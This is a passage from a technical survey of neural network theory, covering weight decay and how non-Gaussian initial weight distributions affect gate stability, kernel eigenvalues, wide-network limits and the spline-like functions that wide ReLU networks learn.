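Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖W‖² to the training loss, which pulls the weights towards zero, not towards W(0). With no gradient from the data, the weights at time t are e^(−λt) W(0). The function shrinks and every gate stays the same, but the distance from initialisation grows. For fan-in weights with d = 1,024 and m = 2^18, ‖W(0)‖_F is about 724, so the distance is about 458 at λt = 1. With Lei and Xie's 13,007 images, the complexity term B/√(2n) is then about 2.8, although the network has learned nothing. After substantial weight decay, norms measured from the origin are more suitable.

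Some proofs of feature learning rely on this pull. According to Tsikouras and colleagues, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2022) used weight decay to rule out stationary points away from the relevant directions, and reported that removing the decay can change the alignment.

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient descent with weight decay enters a neighbourhood of the weights that minimise the training loss. They bound the test error by three terms measuring how well the data cover the input space, how well the network fits the data, and how much the learned function varies between training points. If the fit improves before the variation decays, generalisation comes late, as in grokking. Their bounds depend on quantities along the training path, such as the gradient of the training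 loss, so they do not give a sample size in terms of n and d alone. They also assume activations with a convergent power series around every point, which excludes ReLU.

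## Starting distributions other than the Gaussian

Many networks do not start from Gaussian weights. PyTorch by default draws each weight uniformly from an interval, according to Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*. Networks that store their weights in a few bits often start from discrete values, as Balasubramanian and Ross (2025) note in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*. Whether the earlier proofs survive such a change depends on four properties of the Gaussian law:

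- A neuron's input w · x is rarely close to zero. For every unit-length x, |w · x| is at most R with probability at most 0.8R/κ, which limits how many gates can switch.
- All directions of w are equally likely, which gives the closed formula for H∞ in terms of angles.
- Every open set of directions has positive probability, which makes λ0 positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.
- The tails are light, so the norms of W(0) and the starting outputs stay close to their typical sizes.

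H(0) converges to its infinite-width limit even when the initial weights are not Gaussian, because each neuron contributes a bounded term and Hoeffding's inequality applies to any weight distribution.

The table compares five distributions. Each weight has standard deviation κ, except under the Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance and scale κ. The second column is for small R and the least favourable unit-length input. The third gives the share of neurons that are active for both (1, ½, 0, …, 0) and (1, −½, 0, …, 0).

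| Starting weights | Chance that a gate can switch | Both gates on | λ0 positive for non-parallel inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.80 R/κ | 0.352 | Yes |
| Rows uniform on a sphere of radius κ√d, d ≥ 3 | Below 0.80 R/κ | 0.352 | Yes |
| Independent uniform entries | 0.82 R/κ | 0.375 | Yes |
| Independent entries ±κ | ½, however small R is | 0.500 | No |
| Independent Cauchy entries | 0.64 R/κ | 0.318 | Yes |

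### Spherical and uniform weights

Rescaling each Gaussian row to length κ√d makes it uniform on a sphere. This does not change any gate, so the hidden-layer kernel H(0) has exactly the same distribution as under Gaussian initialisation, at any width. The density of w · x at zero is lower than the Gaussian value by a fraction of about 3/(4d), and ‖W(0)‖_F is exactly κ√(md). Every step of the gate argument therefore carries over.

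The same idea appears in one-bit compressed sensing, the problem of recovering a vector x from the signs of random measurements w · x. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) notes that its guarantees for Gaussian measurements hold for any rotation-invariant distribution, because the signs do not depend on the lengths of the vectors w.

Independent uniform entries are almost as good as Gaussian ones for gate stability, although their distribution is not rotation-invariant. The density of w · x is proportional to the area of a slice through a cube, and a theorem of Keith Ball limits that area. The least favourable input is (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, where the density at zero is about 2% above the Gaussian value. The kernel changes slightly, as the third column shows, so the formula with the angle is only an approximation.

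### Entries of ±κ

When the initial weights are ±κ with random signs, the worst input is (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2. For this input, w · x equals κ(s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are random signs, so it is exactly zero for half of the neurons. Any change in the weights can switch the gates of these neurons, and widening the network does not reduce this fraction.

At the start, half of the neurons have w · x exactly zero. If a gate is off at zero, a quarter of the neurons are on for x. In the first step, other training examples push the neurons at zero along the directions of those examples, and the random output signs send about half of these neurons to each side. The share of neurons that are on for x rises from a quarter to a half, so the kernel entry H(x, x) doubles after one step at any width. If the software treats zero as on, the share instead falls from three quarters to a half.

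The generalisation argument fails at the same point. With Gaussian weights, the error from treating the gates as frozen vanishes as the network widens. But if half of the gates can switch, the bound on this error is of order R√m. Since R is of order 1/√m, the bound stays constant as the width grows.

The trouble depends on exact ties, so it varies a great deal from input to input:

- If x has one non-zero coordinate, |w · x| is always κ and no gate can switch until a neuron has moved that far.
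- If x has k equal non-zero coordinates and k is odd, |w · x| is at least κ/√k.
- If k is even, the share of ties is about √(2/(πk)), which is 8% for k = 100 and 2.5% for k = 1,024.
- For a greyscale image with varied whole-number pixel values and a length of 2,000 before rescaling, the share of ties is at most about 0.04%.

The Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the error in the central limit theorem, implies that for any input the chance that a gate can switch is at most 0.8R/κ + 1.12 Σ|x_i|³. The second term is at least 1.12/√d, so the bound cannot go to zero as the network widens, even for the most evenly spread inputs. A proof that used only this bound would need d to be at least about 80n²/λ0² to keep the kernel's smallest eigenvalue from falling too far. For n = 1,000 and λ0 = ¼, that is over a billion input coordinates.

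A different failure occurs when the gates are stable but too many of them take the same value on different inputs. Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012), in *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements*, observe that every row of ±1 entries gives the same sign for (1, ½, 0, …, 0) and (1, −½, 0, …, 0), because the first coordinate always outweighs the second. The input (1, 0, …, 0) also gets that sign. No two of these three inputs are parallel, but they are linearly dependent and share every gate, so λ0 is zero. The frozen-gate network is therefore linear on them. Even after the inputs are scaled to unit length, it cannot fit the label −1 on (1, 0, …, 0) and +1 on the other two, although it can with a Gaussian start.

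Ai and colleagues prove that only extremely sparse vectors cause such problems. Their bound on the squared recovery error contains a term proportional to the square root of the largest coordinate, so recovery works when no coordinate dominates. For measurement distributions close enough to the Gaussian, the guarantee covers sparse vectors too.

### Universality in wide networks

The output of an untrained network is a sum over many neurons, so the central limit theorem makes it approximately Gaussian whenever the terms have finite variance. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) proves this for networks of any fixed depth whose weights have mean zero and finite moments of every order. The biases must be Gaussian, because an output bias with a fixed non-Gaussian distribution does not average out.

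The limit is always a Gaussian process, but its covariance depends on the distribution of the individual weights, because w · x is a sum of only d terms and d stays fixed as the width grows. For the inputs (1, ½) and (1, −½), the correlation between the two outputs of an infinitely wide ReLU network at initialisation is 0.68 with Gaussian entries, 0.65 with uniform entries and 0.60 with entries ±κ.

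*Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* (Golikov and Yang, 2022) extends the comparison to the whole of training. As the width tends to infinity, the distribution of weights between two wide layers affects training only through its mean and variance. The distribution of input and output weights can matter beyond that, because those matrices have only one large dimension. In the paper's example, one vector U serves as both input and output weights, and the activation equals z for |z| ≤ ½ and zero elsewhere. At input 1, the output is exactly zero if the entries of U are ±1, but tends to about 0.031 if they are standard Gaussian. The hidden-layer weights of a two-layer network are input weights, so their distribution can affect what the network learns at any width.

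For ReLU networks this effect disappears in two cases. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher, 2017) proves that all rotation-invariant weight distributions with the same finite variance give the starting function the same covariance. Under such a distribution, each row of the weight matrix is a random length times an independent, uniformly random direction. Multiplying a ReLU's input by this length multiplies its output by the same length, so only the mean square of the length affects the covariance. The proof shows that the covariance k, as a function of the angle θ between two inputs, satisfies k″ + k = K sin θ, where only the constant K depends on the weight distribution.

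The other case is high-dimensional inputs with spread-out coordinates. If the weights are independent with mean zero and a finite third moment, the covariance tends to the Gaussian one as the input dimension d grows, as long as the largest coordinate of a unit-length input shrinks faster than d^(−1/4). Tsuchida and colleagues found this condition reasonable for face images and speech recordings. They also sampled networks with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons per layer and up to 128 hidden layers, using t-distributions and a family that runs from Gaussian to uniform. The angles between hidden vectors matched the Gaussian theory. But they generated the inputs by random rotation, which spreads out their coordinates, so the experiment does not test the sparse inputs for which the distributions differ most.

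The width needed for the Gaussian limit to be accurate depends on the assumptions. *Wide neural networks with general weights*, from January 2026, gives a 1/√width rate for independent non-Gaussian weights with Gaussian biases. For a single input, a network with one hidden layer needs weights with 20 finite moments, and each further layer doubles that number. The same rate holds jointly for several inputs under extra conditions on the limiting covariance and with twice as many moments. Balasubramanian and Ross require only slightly more than four moments and no condition on the covariance, but their rate is much slower. The error falls like width^(−1/6) with one hidden layer and at best like width^(−1/36) with two. With one hidden layer, cutting the error tenfold takes a million times as many neurons, compared with 100 times as many at the 1/√width rate. These results describe only the network's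 function at initialisation and do not bound the test error.

### Heavy tails

Weights with infinite variance lead to a different limit. Suppose the chance that a weight exceeds t falls like t^(−α) with α below 2. The largest of m such weights is of order m^(1/α), the same order as their sum, so a few terms dominate the sum. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) quotes the generalised central limit theorem for this case, which states that suitably scaled sums tend to an α-stable distribution. This family of heavy-tailed distributions includes the Cauchy (α = 1) and has the Gaussian as its limiting case (α = 2).

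Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, prove that deep networks with weights drawn from a stable distribution converge to a stable process, whose outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly stable. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) extends the result to other weight distributions with similar tails. Some neurons keep a noticeable share of the output in this heavy-tailed limit, whereas every neuron's share vanishes in the Gaussian limit. *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) traces this observation to Neal's experiments in 1996.

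Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2022), in *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations*, analyse training when both layers of a two-layer ReLU network start from stable weights. The output must be scaled by (m log m)^(−1/α), where the logarithm appears because ReLU leaves large positive hidden values unchanged. After rescaling, the starting kernel tends to a random matrix rather than a fixed one. Two infinitely wide networks with different random seeds can therefore learn different functions from the same data, even if both starting functions are zero. Gradient descent still brings the training error to zero at a geometric rate, with high probability.

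Much of this randomness comes from the output weights. The hidden-layer part of the kernel is a sum of a_r² x_i · x_j over the neurons that are active for both inputs, and when a_r has heavy tails, a few neurons dominate the sum. If the output weights are ±1 and only the hidden weights have heavy tails, every term is bounded and the hidden-layer kernel has a fixed limit as before. The gates are also more stable, because when the hidden weights are Cauchy with scale κ, w · x has scale κ‖x‖₁, which is at least κ.

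With Cauchy hidden weights and a scaling factor of 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden neurons, the network's starting outputs grow like √m. Training must then move the weights far to cancel these outputs, unless the neurons start in mirrored pairs whose outputs already cancel. Mirroring does not help Lei and Xie's bound, because its random-feature term depends on the sizes of the hidden values. At 2^18 neurons, that term would be several hundred times larger with Cauchy weights than with Gaussian ones.

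### Breakpoints and curvature in one dimension

When the input is a single number x, one can see how the starting distribution shapes the function that a wide network learns. Neuron r computes ReLU(w_r x + b_r), where b_r is its bias, so its graph has a corner at the breakpoint −b_r/w_r. Jin and Montúfar study a network with no scaling factor in front, whose output weights start with variance 1/m, and train all weights with the same step size. The gradients of the output weights are then about √m times larger than those of the hidden weights, so nearly all the change during training is in the output layer.

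Training therefore behaves like linear regression on fixed features, and gradient descent ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squared changes δ_r in the output weights. A change δ_r adds δ_r|w_r| to the slope at that neuron's breakpoint. Suppose the neurons with breakpoints in a short interval must together bend the function by an amount b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cheapest way costs b² divided by the sum of their w_r². Adding up all the intervals gives a total cost of

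(1/m) ∫ g″(x)² / ζ(x) dx,

where g is the change in the function, and ζ(x) is the density of breakpoints at x times the mean square of w for neurons that break there. Bending is cheap where ζ is large.

Jin and Montúfar prove that the trained network is within order 1/√m of the curve that minimises this integral while fitting the data. They first subtract a straight line from the labels, since adding a straight line doesn't change g″. With a mirrored start, the integral penalises the curvature of the learned function itself.

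If w is uniform on (−1, 1) and b is uniform on (−2, 2), ζ equals 1/16 everywhere on [−2, 2]. The minimiser of ∫g″² is the natural cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces with no curvature at its ends. For the data points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), it is

g(x) = 1 − (3/2)x² + ½|x|³.

If w and b are both standard Gaussians, ζ(x) is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². The breakpoints cluster around zero, and the penalty for bending is four times as large at x = 1 as at x = 0. The optimal g″ between data points is ζ times a linear function. For the same three points, g″(x) = −3.50 (1 − |x|)/(1 + x²)². The next table adds a case with more tightly clustered breakpoints.

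| Starting distribution | ζ(x) proportional to | g″(0) | g(½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w uniform on (−1, 1), b uniform on (−2, 2) | 1 | −3.0 | 0.69 |
| w and b Gaussian, both with variance 1 | 1/(1 + x²)² | −3.5 | 0.66 |
| w Gaussian with variance 1, b with variance 0.1 | 1/(0.1 + x²)² | −5.9 | 0.59 |

Straight lines between the points would give g(½) = 0.5. All three networks fit the data perfectly, and they differ at new inputs only because of their initialisation. In Jin and Montúfar's experiments with uniform starting weights, the gap between trained networks and the predicted curve shrank as 1/√m.

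Stopping training early replaces the exact fit with a smoothing spline, which balances errors on the data against curvature. When the inputs have several dimensions, and the weight vectors are drawn uniformly from the sphere and the biases uniformly from a wide enough range, the learned function is a sum of cubed distances to the training inputs plus a linear function.

### Choosing the start to suit the data

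Jin and Montúfar show that a suitable starting distribution can produce any penalty 1/ζ, and they suggest using this to build in assumptions about smoothness. They do not derive a generalisation bound, but the random-feature calculation from the section on starting matrices gives one. If the inputs and breakpoints lie in an interval of length L, a network that learns g belongs to a class with Rademacher complexity at most

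(L/√n) · √( ∫ζ dx · ∫ g″²/ζ dx ).

The smallest possible value is L∫|g″|dx/√n, reached when ζ is proportional to |g″|. Suppose all the curvature of the target lies in one tenth of the interval and has constant size there. Matching ζ to this curvature makes the complexity about 3.2 times smaller than with an even ζ, so a tenth of the examples give the same guarantee. If half of the breakpoints stay evenly spread in case the guess about where the curvature lies is wrong, the complexity is still about 2.3 times smaller.

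Arora and colleagues' label term yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y can improve in the same way if the kernel of the new distribution replaces H∞. For two inputs 0.1 radians apart with opposite labels, the term is about 109 with the Gaussian start. It drops to 4 with a start that places every gate's boundary between the two inputs, so that each neuron is on for exactly one of them. If the labels are equal, this start is worse than the Gaussian, raising the term from about 2 to 4.

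These improvements require knowledge from outside the training sample, because W(0) cannot depend on the labels that the bound uses. One option is to choose the distribution using separate data. Another is to fix a list of candidates in advance and apply a union bound over them. With 100 candidates, n = 13,007 and δ = 0.05, the last term of the theorem rises from 0.036 to 0.054, a small increase that is worthwhile if one of the candidates suits the target.

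Adapting the starting distribution to the training inputs, without using the labels, can reduce the width needed to approximate the starting kernel. In *Generalized Leverage Score Sampling for Neural Networks*, Lee, Shen and colleagues (2020) draw neurons more often where their gates contribute most to the kernel matrix, then reweight each neuron so that the average kernel stays the same as under the Gaussian start. Approximating this kernel takes a number of neurons roughly proportional to its effective dimension, which is at most n. The trained network approximates the same kernel predictor as under the Gaussian start, so the limiting test error does not change. However, their theorem for the trained network shows only that a width polynomial in n, d, 1/λ0 and the accuracy is enough, without giving the exponents, so it does not establish that the adapted start needs fewer neurons than the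 Gaussian one.
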